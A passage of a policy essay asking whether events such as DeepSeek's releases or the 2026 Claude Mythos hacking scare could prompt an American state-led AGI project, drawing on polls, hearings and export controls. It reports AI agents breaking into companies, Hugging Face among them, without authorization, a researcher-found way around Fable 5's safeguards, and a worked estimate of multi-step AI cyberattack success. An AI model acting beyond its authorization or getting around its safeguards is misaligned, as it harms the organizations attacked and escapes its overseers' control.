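Gibbons finds the analogy useful in one respect, which is that an American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of a frontier lab can likewise decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. The analogy fails in other respects, because nobody releases nuclear weapons to the public, and most of the harm from an AI model would come later, from people who misuse it. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and most Americans tell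 pollsters they are uncomfortable with that authority. A state-led AGI project would take the decision to deploy away from company executives, but it would probably give it to the president unless Congress added a further check.

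## Was DeepSeek a Sputnik moment?

On January 20, 2025, two months after the commission called for an AGI program, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. The release gave Congress a better reason to consider such a program. Within a week, investors, senators and President Trump were talking about R1, and many people compared it to Sputnik, but no American crash program followed.

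### What R1 cost

Anyone could download R1, which performed about as well as o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had released in full the month before. At about the same time, three other Chinese labs announced models that they said could match o1. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, written by Yasir Atalan for the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that the Chinese government may have orchestrated the releases, but gives no evidence.

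DeepSeek's free app soon overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's U.S. App Store chart. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. The company lost $589 billion in market value, and U.S. stocks overall lost about $1 trillion, according to the *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025).

Investors were reacting largely to DeepSeek's reported training cost of about $5.6 million. That was the cost of training V3, the model DeepSeek then used to build R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying roughly 2.8 million hours of Nvidia chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure excluded salaries, earlier research, failed experiments, the cost of buying the chips, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

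Even so, V3 was cheap. In his *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), Fist, who works on technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it cost about a tenth as much as equivalent American models from eight months earlier. He adds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold every year, so some of the saving was to be expected:

expected saving over eight months = 4^(8/12) ≈ 2.5 times

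DeepSeek seems to have done something unusual with V3, though the estimates are rough. Fist concludes that the model was not far off the trend, but his own numbers leave another factor of four to explain, which is a full year of ordinary progress.

DeepSeek had also done this publicly, releasing its V3 report in December 2024, a month before the panic. From the New World, a newsletter whose author worked on AI policy in Washington, reports that nobody there mentioned DeepSeek in 2024. Officials noticed only when the app topped the charts and share prices fell. In Birkland's terms, politicians and the public learned of those two alarming events at the same time, which had not happened with the technical report.

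### A wake-up call for whom?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment", as Hetzner (2025) reported in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*. On January 27, Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries," which he said should be "laser focused on competing to win." He was urging companies to work harder and did not offer to have the government do the work.

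That day Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, repeated the Sputnik comparison on the Senate floor. He warned in *Artificial Intelligence* that the country would fall behind if Congress did not lead, and he hoped that both parties would do more on AI that year. He did not name a program or a sum of money.

In the spring of 2024, a bipartisan Senate group led by Schumer had already called for $32 billion a year in "emergency" spending on non-defense AI (Bhide 2025), about a quarter of what a Manhattan-scale effort would cost in its peak year. Under Kingdon's theory, we would expect officials to take up such a proposal once everyone had recognized the problem. But Schumer's party had just lost control of the Senate when DeepSeek's model came out, and Congress did not provide the money.

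Other senators were unsure what DeepSeek had achieved, whereas few people in 1957 doubted that Sputnik was in orbit. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, asked whether DeepSeek's model was really as powerful as the company said, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). John Cornyn, a Republican, relayed a suggestion that China might be lying, but thought an open model could help American companies, which could build on it. Ted Cruz blamed President Biden, and Mike Rounds thought the country was on the right track.

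A House science subcommittee held a hearing, "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive," on April 8, 78 days after R1's release, with four witnesses. Johnson's hearings on Sputnik had begun 52 days after the launch and had 73 witnesses. Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, testified that his "worst fears" of an AI Sputnik had come true. Fist called the analogy misleading because DeepSeek's models were about eight months behind the best American ones, were free for anyone to use, and relied heavily on American technology.

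People who call something a Sputnik moment don't necessarily want the government to respond as it did to Sputnik. Thierer wanted lighter rules, more foreign talent and a halt to the almost 1,000 AI proposals pending in states and cities, and he said that America would not beat China by copying it. Fist wanted federal prizes for open models, a large research program to understand how AI models work, and a government team able to judge foreign models before they made the news.

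The members were also divided. In *Transcript* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025), Brian Babin, the full committee's Republican chair, praised private investment and warned against imitating China. Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, accused the administration of sabotaging American AI by firing scientists and cutting grants. None of the four members who made opening statements asked for a state-led AGI project.

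### What the government did next

The administration did a great deal about AI in the year after R1, but it had already planned much of this. The table separates the measures that DeepSeek probably caused from those that just came afterward.

| Measure | Date | Link to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Order on American AI leadership | January 23, 2025 | Very weak: Trump signed it before the market fell |
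| Bans on official devices | From January 2025 | Direct |
| Limits on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | April 2025, reversed in July | Partial |
| Proposed cuts to research agencies | Spring 2025 | None |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Weak: the January order had called for it |
| CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek | September 2025 | Direct |
| Genesis Mission | November 2025 | None that is clear |

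The Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and several states banned DeepSeek from their devices because they feared it would send data to China. They had no reason to ban the app before people started using it.

Export controls are harder to judge. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the Biden administration issued a much broader rule a week before R1 appeared. After R1, some members of Congress asked for limits on the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing rules. The Trump administration imposed a license requirement on the H20 in April, but officials had considered one before DeepSeek became famous. The administration withdrew Biden's broader rule in May and agreed in July to let H20 sales resume. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip. A government that thought it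 was racing China to a decisive weapon would probably not have agreed to let China buy the chips to build it.

DeepSeek's success was also ambiguous evidence about export controls. Atalan argued that it showed Chinese engineers innovating around the controls, and wanted narrower ones with better enforcement. Fist cited the remark by DeepSeek's founder that his problem was never money but the embargo on high-end chips, and wanted to keep the controls. Both could use DeepSeek's success to support policies they might well have favored anyway. From the New World makes a similar complaint about Washington in general, which it says kept talking about export controls and infrastructure as before.

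### The same headings in 1958

The economist Alex Tabarrok compared DeepSeek to Sputnik on his blog, Marginal Revolution. The information in the next table about the Sputnik years and the proposed research cuts comes from his post. The table also includes other American measures from 2025.

| Area | After Sputnik | After DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| New agencies | ARPA and NASA | None; the AI Safety Institute became CAISI |
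| Research money | Funding for the National Science Foundation (NSF) tripled in a year | Trump proposed cutting the NSF by 56 percent and the National Institutes of Health by nearly 40 percent |
| Education | Student loans, new mathematics courses, more homework | An order promoting AI education, without a large new budget |
| Immigration | Looser rules | Tighter rules, including a $100,000 fee for many new skilled-worker visas |

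Tabarrok sees bold competition in the 1950s and "anxiety and retreat" in 2025. The contrast is real, but the table exaggerates it. Tabarrok himself doubts that Sputnik loosened the immigration rules, and the most important change came only in 1965. Congress also rejected most of the research cuts proposed in 2025, leaving the NSF with slightly less than the year before. So research funding tripled after Sputnik and stayed roughly level after DeepSeek.

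The larger problem is that the right-hand column mostly lists policies the Trump administration already wanted. Trump had campaigned on tariffs and immigration, and his quarrel with universities had little to do with Chinese AI. DeepSeek did not cause these policies, so the column supports only the weaker claim that it failed to change them. That is still surprising if evidence of a rival's progress influences policy as much as advocates of an AGI project expect.

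### Why was the response so different?

In a second post, Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. Deep Seek Moment*, Tabarrok considers four explanations his readers suggested, then gives his own.

Some readers thought that DeepSeek was not very impressive. Tabarrok replies that this misses the point, because he had used DeepSeek as a symbol of China's rise as an exporter, manufacturer and military power. His reply works well for the question of why America has not responded to China, but less well for the question of whether one event can set off a program. Sputnik was also a symbol, but the rocket that launched it could carry a hydrogen bomb to an American city, whereas DeepSeek's R1 model gave China no comparable new weapon.

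Other readers said that Americans saw the Soviet Union as an existential threat but do not see China that way. Some Americans do, including Brett Guthrie, the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, whom Thierer quoted using the word "existential". Tabarrok thinks that greater fear would have led to more tariffs and less immigration, rather than more money for universities. He may be right about universities, but a frightened government could still pay for weapons, and an AGI project would look more like a weapons program than a university grant.

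Tabarrok's colleague Garett Jones points to demographics. The median American was 30 in 1950 and is about 39 now, and older voters may be more cautious. Tabarrok doubts that the population has changed enough to explain the difference, and notes that Trump's coalition is angry and disruptive rather than cautious.

The fourth suggestion was that the government has less money and political room to spare than it did in 1957. Tabarrok agrees but thinks preferences matter more, and the budget supports his view. In July 2025, Congress passed a tax and spending law that the Congressional Budget Office expected to add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. Three years of AGI spending at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would cost about a ninth of that, so Congress could have borrowed the money if it had wanted the project.

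Tabarrok prefers to blame zero-sum thinking, the belief that one group can gain only if another loses. He cites research finding that it has grown in the United States and is associated with support for tariffs and opposition to immigration. A zero-sum thinker tends to see money for a leading university as a gift to the elite, whatever its scientists discover. Zero-sum thinking explains the research and immigration rows of the table fairly well.

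The theory does much less to explain why there was no crash program. The commission's case for an AGI project was itself based on the zero-sum assumption that China's gain would be America's loss. Such thinking was also common during the Cold War, which produced the hydrogen bomb and Apollo. The theory also doesn't fit the decisions to sell China more chips, which reflected a belief that both sides could profit.

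Atalan's explanation is better on this point. In his view, R1 was not a Sputnik moment because Chinese models still depended on American hardware, and because the AI race is continuous, with no single achievement that settles who is ahead. The dependence on hardware meant Trump could at least try to slow DeepSeek by withholding chips, an option Eisenhower did not have because the Soviet space program did not rely on American rockets. Restrictions are far cheaper than a national program, so a government that can impose them will probably try them first.

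Atalan also warned that the next Chinese breakthrough might become a real Sputnik moment if Washington did not adapt. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* likewise describes alarm but no turning point. The commentator Fareed Zakaria disagreed, arguing in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment* that DeepSeek was in some ways a bigger deal than Sputnik, because few Americans in 1957 believed that the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than theirs. If he was right about its importance, the weak response is even harder to explain.

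The last possibility is that private companies responded to DeepSeek, so the government did not have to. In 1957, no American company was going to build a space program with its own money. By 2025, the largest technology companies were spending over $200 billion a year on research and development, more than the federal government did, according to Marginal Revolution. Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in data centers, became public on January 21, the day after R1's release. At the April hearing, Babin cited it as evidence of progress "without unnecessary government intervention."

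This is the most convincing explanation, though "answered" is the wrong word. The partners had planned Stargate before R1, and Microsoft and Meta had announced enormous budgets for the year before Nvidia's shares fell. The companies were already racing one another, and they mostly carried on. Supporters of a state project therefore still had to explain what the government would add, as Ball had asked about the commission's proposal.

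DeepSeek made that question harder to answer because its model was so cheap. Sputnik was a sign that the United States had spent too little on rockets, but many investors took R1 as a sign that American companies had spent too much on chips, which is why Nvidia's shares fell. Atalan argued that cheaper AI would raise total demand for chips, much as more efficient engines can raise total demand for fuel, and spending since then has supported his argument. But in January 2025, it was hard to cite a rival that claimed to have trained its model for $5.6 million as a reason for a program costing tens of thousands of times as much.

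### The second time

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, on April 24, 2026. The stock analyst Ivan Su expected little reaction because V4 continued a trend, and "trends don't make headlines the way shocks do" (Liu, 2026, *China's AI upstart DeepSeek drops new model*). The largest early effects were on Chinese shares, according to Fortune (2026). A Chinese chipmaker that supplies Huawei rose 10 percent, while two of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors fell by more than 9 percent.

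Experts at CFR also described a more muted reaction than in 2025. One of them, Chris McGuire, thought V4 showed that the American lead was holding. DeepSeek charged far less for V4 than American companies did for comparable models, but two of its Chinese competitors charged even less. DeepSeek also admitted that it lacked the chips to serve the best version of V4 to most customers.

CAISI measured an eight-month lag for V4, the same lag Fist gave for DeepSeek's models in early 2025. The methods differ, so the match may be partly luck, but the alarm clearly faded without China falling much further behind. Many Americans had believed the US was years ahead until R1 came out in January 2025, so R1 changed their view of the lead in a way that V4 did not.

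V4 also weakens the argument that Washington stayed calm about R1 because the model depended on American hardware. If that were the reason, V4 should have caused more concern, since DeepSeek had adapted it to run on Huawei's chips. Officials may have discounted this because they believed DeepSeek had still trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips. However, Fortune reports that the company said it trained the model on Huawei's.

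The day before V4's release, the White House accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. On release day, the State Department sent its embassies a cable telling them to raise the matter with foreign governments and naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Telepolis.pl's *Nowy model DeepSeek nie podoba się USA. Oskarżają Chiny o kradzież*. Anthropic had already accused the same three companies of using 24,000 fake accounts to send 16 million queries to its Claude models. China called the accusations baseless. If American officials believed the accusations, they had reason to see V4 as partly evidence of theft, and the natural responses to theft are penalties and better security.

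The surprise returned briefly in July, when Moonshot and Alibaba released new models. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, an article in a newspaper owned by Alibaba, that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Later government tests of Moonshot's model were less flattering. Even in July, the three questions Chow found Washington asking were how tightly to control access to American models, whether to restrict Chinese ones at home, and how to get more of the world to use American AI, not whether the government should build AGI.

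DeepSeek then released V4.1-Flash in September, charging as little as 60 cents per million output tokens (fragments of words) (Franzen 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). An October update made a "big splash" in the industry, according to Osawa's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry*.

The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* reports that two days after that update, the Department of Homeland Security published an order telling civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The order was not a response to V4.1. The department's secretary had signed it on July 24, before V4.1 existed and 18 months after R1, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Outlook India's *US Orders Removal Of DeepSeek From Federal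 Agency Systems* adds that the risks the department cited do not establish that DeepSeek has passed government data to China.

So the alarm had weakened by 2026 while the restrictions had grown. Congress followed the same course. Two House committees began investigating Chinese models in April, the month of V4's release, and announced their findings on November 20 in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). In their joint report, also published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they warn that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their main example is a Zhipu model that an American lab judged comparable to an American model from five months earlier at building complete cyberattacks. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months, but the committees are more concerned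 that anyone can download Zhipu's model and cheaply remove its safeguards.

In their foreword, the two chairmen compare Chinese AI to Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones, cheap products that spread through the American economy before Washington acted. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion program to remove Chinese network equipment. Baumgartner and Jones would call this comparison a change of policy image, and it suggests different remedies from Sputnik's. The committees want to find out where Chinese models are running, punish distillation and build an American alternative to cheap open models. The government could subsidize or buy that alternative without taking control of a frontier lab.

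## Can gradual AI progress produce a sudden shock?

DeepSeek's V4 caused little alarm because it continued a trend, and most AI progress looks that way from outside. Companies release stronger models every few weeks, anyone can try them, and people adjust to each one before the next arrives. Sputnik was the first satellite, whereas each new AI model is mostly somewhat better at things earlier models could already do. If a government will mobilize only after a surprise, AI progress may never lead it to do so.

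The American lead makes a surprise even less likely. In The Hill's *No, DeepSeek isn’t America’s AI Sputnik moment* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye argued that DeepSeek had replicated existing models at lower cost, and that the United States was not lagging as it had been in 1957. A release by the country in second place can show that the leader is only slightly ahead, but not that it has lost its lead. Laye still wanted an "Apollo Program for AI", so someone can reject the Sputnik comparison and support a large national effort.

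Opinion can also shift without any single event. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, observed that competition with China had not yet produced a Sputnik moment, but that more and more people in Washington thought the United States had fallen behind or might soon. In the threshold model, pressure that builds this slowly can still change policy abruptly. So even if gradualists are right that there will be no shock, the government might still start a project.

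### A jump in belief

The main reply to gradualism is that a shock is a jump in what people believe, which can happen while the technology improves smoothly. Suppose that an index of AI capability rises by 15 points a year in both countries, and that the rival is four months behind:

actual gap = 15 × 4/12 = 5 points

If American officials thought the rival was 12 months behind, they expected a gap of 15 points. When the rival releases a model that anyone can test, they revise their estimate by 10 points in a day, although neither side's progress has changed. More generally:

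size of the surprise = yearly growth × (believed lag − actual lag, in months) ÷ 12

| Case | Believed lag | Actual lag | Growth per year | Surprise | Who leads afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials had underestimated the rival | 12 months | 4 months | 15 points | 10 points | US, by 5 |
| The rival's next release | 4 months | 4 months | 15 points | 0 points | US, by 5 |
| The same mistake when progress is faster | 12 months | 4 months | 30 points | 20 points | US, by 10 |
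| The rival reveals a secret model | 4 months | 4 months *ahead* | 15 points | 10 points | Rival, by 5 |

The first two rows resemble R1 and V4. In the third, faster progress makes the same mistake about timing more shocking, even if the progress is perfectly steady. In the last row, officials revise their estimate by no more than in the first, but they learn that they have lost the lead, which would probably matter far more politically.

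Real officials would not update their estimates so neatly. Several senators doubted DeepSeek's claims in 2025, and an official who gave the new evidence half weight would move by 5 points instead of 10. Officials also have to notice the release. Machine learning specialists discussed R1 immediately, but *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of mainstream attention to a week later. The study bases that date on app rankings, share prices and press coverage rather than its own Bluesky data.

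In late 2024, an op-ed in The Hill called a DeepSeek reasoning model "AI's Sputnik moment", so the claim that nobody in Washington mentioned the company that year is slightly too strong. Manning (2025) used "The New Sputnik Moment" as a subtitle in *China's AI Surge*, six days before R1 appeared. These early warnings were public but changed little, so publishing information about a rival does not ensure that officials absorb it gradually.

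### Thresholds and secrets

Smooth progress can also produce a sudden change in what a system is good for. Suppose that an AI system must complete 20 steps in a row to break into a network, and that one failure ends the attempt. If it completes each step 90 percent of the time, its chance of success is:

0.90^20 ≈ 12 percent

If an attack requires 20 independent steps that must all succeed, an AI that completes each step 90 percent of the time has a 12 percent chance of completing the attack. At 95 percent per step the chance is 36 percent, and at 99 percent it is 82 percent. Tests of single steps would show a modest improvement from 90 to 99 percent, while the attack went from usually failing to usually succeeding. Real systems can often recover from mistakes, so the change might be less abrupt, but officials who watch average scores could still miss it. Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model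 whose hacking ability drew a government response in 2026, may be an example.

Secrecy can produce a shock more directly because people cannot get used to progress they have not seen. A government or company could improve a hidden model in small steps for a year and then reveal it all at once. Keeping a model secret has drawbacks, since it earns no revenue and outsiders cannot help improve it. But a developer seeking a decisive military advantage might accept those drawbacks.

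### Two possible AI Sputniks

Huw Roberts, writing for RUSI soon after R1's release, defined a genuine Sputnik moment as one in which China surpassed American capabilities. He thought this unlikely in the medium term if progress continued to depend on scaling up models, because China lacked chips. But he saw two other ways China could pull ahead.

In Roberts's first scenario, China gains more from applying AI. Chinese companies had concentrated on commercial uses and lower costs, and Roberts thought China already led in areas like installing robots and building smart cities. If these advantages compounded, Americans would gradually realize that they had chosen the wrong path. An AGI project would be an odd response to that realization. A country that had fallen behind in using AI would more plausibly subsidize robots or help its factories adopt the models it already had.

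In the second scenario, which is closer to the original Sputnik, Chinese companies make rapid progress with a different kind of advanced AI, perhaps one modeled on the brain, while American companies spend nearly all their money on larger versions of the current kind. American officials might have little warning, because the usual comparisons would cover the wrong technology. Roberts offered no evidence that such a breakthrough was close. He saw signs that some aspects of scaling might be reaching their limits, but American models have improved quickly since then, which makes it less likely that the United States has chosen the wrong approach.

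### Did the releases of 2025 and 2026 change opinion?

If people get used to AI, public concern should stay roughly flat after new releases, but if releases cause shocks, concern should jump soon after the important ones. Our World in Data warns that comparable long-run data on public opinion about AI is rare, but a few pollsters have asked the same questions more than once.

In the longest series, from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's launch, and has barely moved since. YouGov asked whether people worried that AI would end the human race in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and again that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reports the result from just before R1's release, and YouGov (2025) reports two from after it.

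Answers to other poll questions have shifted more. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Gallup (2026) asked whether AI does more harm than good overall and found the largest recent rise among adults under 30.

| Source | Share who agreed | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 38% (Dec 2022), 52% (summer 2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |
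| YouGov and MarketingProfs | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 46% (Apr 2023), 43% (Nov 2023), 36% (Dec 2024), 37% (Mar 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
| YouGov | AI's effects on society will be negative | 34% (Dec 2024), 40% (Mar 2025), 41% (Apr 2025), 47% (June 2025) |
| Birnbaum | More harm than good in daily life | 44% (Apr 2025), 55% (Mar 2026) |
| Gallup | More harm than good, ages 18 to 29 | 30% (2023), 27% (2024), 36% (2025), 47% (2026) |

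DeepSeek released R1 between the December 2024 and March 2025 polls. Fear of extinction rose by one point between them, which is within sampling error for polls of about 1,100 people. The share expecting harm to society rose by six points, barely more than sampling error would produce, and it rose by another six between April and June, long after the panic about DeepSeek. Fear of extinction had also fallen by ten points between April 2023 and December 2024, while models were improving, which fits habituation well.

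Getting used to AI explains the later increases less well, because many people, especially the young, became more negative about it. Worry about jobs is probably part of the reason. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 73 percent of adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61 percent two years earlier. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27 percent of workers worried that technology would make their own jobs obsolete, up seven points from the year before. But YouGov (2026) found no significant change in expectations about jobs between September 2025 and February 2026, despite the new models released in those months.

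Fear of human extinction from AI has also become partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who are concerned has risen from 42 to 61 percent since 2023, while the share of conservatives has fallen from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups saw the same AI releases, so people seem to be influenced partly by politicians and commentators.

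None of these polls shows a jump in opinion that we can trace to one release in 2025 or 2026. They cannot rule out a brief jump, because opinion could have jumped after R1 and settled again by March. Even the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), which repeats the same core questions to about 1,300 people, has waves roughly four months apart. Pollsters would have to ask every week to isolate the effect of a single release.

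### Attention without priority

Search data are available more often than surveys but are hard to interpret. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) combines monthly Google searches for 20 AI terms into an index of public attention. The index has a correlation of 0.57 with the share of Americans who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI, but this is based on only three dates. With so few points, even a correlation of 0.9 could easily be due to chance.

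The clearest recent surge in attention followed a researcher's warning. Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?* reports that Google searches for "will AI kill us all" rose by more than 5,000 percent in September 2026 after a former Anthropic researcher accused the industry of playing with people's lives. The absolute increase may have been small, since going from two searches to 102 is also a 5,000 percent rise. That month, 69 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown. Yet the share who thought AI was harming society rose only from 36 percent in August to 39 percent, a change that could be due to chance (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

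So attention can jump while opinion hardly moves. One reason may be that many people already held alarming beliefs and did not act on them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll taken in May and June in which 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent listed AI among their two most important issues. An event would only have to make AI a higher priority for those voters, which could happen much faster than a change in their beliefs. This is the best reason to doubt that three flat years in Pew's survey mean the public can no longer be shocked.

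But a shocked public might not want the government to race other countries on AI. In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent said developing AI safely mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 percent said the opposite. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten want the government to make human control of AI a high priority, while just under half say the same about competing with China. Many people want both when they don't have to choose, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China.

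### Officials who were not watching

Large mistakes about AI are more likely in Congress, because many of its members have paid the subject little attention. *What Washington Says About AGI*, an analysis of lawmakers' public statements, identified roughly 20 members who took AGI seriously. According to the summary from LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), Claude, the AI model used to gather the quotes, could find nothing substantial about AI from 151 others, more than a quarter of Congress. Some of them may follow AI without speaking about it publicly, and Claude may have missed some statements. But people get used to AI progress only if they see it, so a member who has not followed AI for three years could be as surprised by the next demonstration as the public was by ChatGPT.

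Lawmakers seem to be growing more aware of AGI. After a House hearing in June 2025, Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said lawmakers showed an understanding that "would have been unthinkable just months ago." At a roundtable in April 2026, members' worries ranged from federal workers' chatbots to AI systems that might refuse military orders on moral grounds, according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). As lawmakers become better informed, the next revision to their views should be smaller, unless a rival has made progress in secret.

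### What would be hardest to get used to?

AlphaGo's victories at the board game Go may be the closest AI has come to a Sputnik, though it was China that felt behind. Many of its leading computer scientists watched the matches in person, and the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the matches showed China how much AI would matter and how the country trailed the West. Anyone who knew the rules could see who had won, without arguing about benchmarks. Beijing released its AI strategy only two months after the 2017 match in China, which is very little time to write a national plan. If the matches influenced the strategy, AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the South Korean champion Lee Sedol probably mattered more.

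An American equivalent would need a similarly clear result showing that the United States had lost the lead. For example, China might reveal a secret system by disabling a well-defended military network that no American model could penetrate. Officials could not dismiss the system as a cheaper copy. They would have no earlier versions to compare it with, and they would have to wonder what else they had missed.

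AIR-10, the system that would speed up AI research tenfold, would be a more important advance, but some forecasters expect it to draw little attention when it arrives. The first sign would probably be engineers inside a company finishing their work sooner. If intelligence agencies found that a Chinese lab had such a system, the president would have to persuade Congress to pay for a Manhattan-scale response without a public demonstration to cite.

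## Do AI security crises push governments towards a state project?

A break-in is hard for officials to ignore, whereas they can easily miss a lab's research speeding up. In 2026 the American government had to deal with AI models that were unusually good at hacking, AI agents that broke into companies without permission, and suspected Chinese espionage around Nvidia. By December 4 it had responded with testing, temporary export controls, a voluntary accord and two task forces, but had not announced a state AGI project.

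### Who did the harm?

What officials ask for after a crisis depends heavily on who caused it. If a person or a foreign state attacks with AI, officials want to defend government networks and get early access to the strongest models to help with that defense. If a rival steals models or chips, they try to protect secrets better and cut off the rival's supply. If AI agents act without authorization, officials have no enemy to defeat, and they focus on the company that was supposed to control the agents.

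| Crisis | Response it invites | Closest case in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attacks with AI | Stronger defenses, and early access to models for the state | Claude Mythos, which raised fears of such attacks |
| A rival steals models or chips | Secrecy, guards and export controls | Suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips |
| AI agents act without authorization | Inspection, incident reports or a halt | The break-in at Hugging Face |

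Theft probably leads most naturally to a state project, because governments already run laboratories with guards, security clearances and isolated computers. Unauthorized agents make a state project harder to win support for, since a government that took over a lab would also take the blame for the lab's next accident.

The next table lists the main federal responses of 2026 and compares each with the ladder of state involvement, which runs from voluntary testing to a state laboratory.

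| Date | Response | What it followed | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Order on government review before release | Claude Mythos | Voluntary testing |
| June 12 | Export controls on two Anthropic models | A report of a way around one model's safeguards | Soft nationalization, for 18 days |
| September 29 | White House accord | Break-ins by AI agents, and calls for slower development | Below the lowest rung |
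| October 4 | Super Intelligence Force | The accord | None yet, since it studies and coordinates |
| November 5 | Justice Department task force | No single incident | None, since it enforces existing law |
| December 3 | Deadlines for the accord | The accord | Still below the lowest rung |

### From Mythos to the June order

In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had formidable hacking abilities, and withheld it from the public. Trump had set out on his first day in office to free AI from government constraints, but by early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), his White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. Hardin (2026) called Mythos "a wakeup call" in *White House working group on AI*, a statement from the campaign group Future of Life Institute.

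The White House then retreated a little. Trump had planned to sign a broad order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects." Mitchell's (2026) *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* says he reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders. The original version gave the government 90 days to review a model, and the final one gave it 30. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* attributes the delay to concern that the first version would hurt American competitiveness. Fear of losing the race therefore seems to have reduced the government's role, although the 2024 commission wanted that fear to expand it.

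The order Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. These provisions explicitly do not authorize mandatory licensing.

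Much of the rest is about defense. It directs agencies to strengthen military and civilian networks, sets up a clearinghouse to find and patch software flaws, and offers tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. We would expect these measures after a scare about attacks, and they took about two months.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Ten days after the order ruled out licensing, government restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw its best models. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On June 12 it applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States.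 Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called it unprecedented. DW reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

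It is unclear how much the controls improved safety. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 found in the Amazon report. The company had an interest in saying so, but if it is right, the government had withdrawn an American product while a Chinese one with the same ability remained available. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the reported technique. The government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. They had lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a "fragile truce."

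This was the most coercive federal step of the year. For 18 days the government decided who could use a finished model, which fits soft nationalization. But it met neither part of the test for a state-led project, because Anthropic remained free to train whatever it liked and the controls did not give the government a copy to deploy as it wished.

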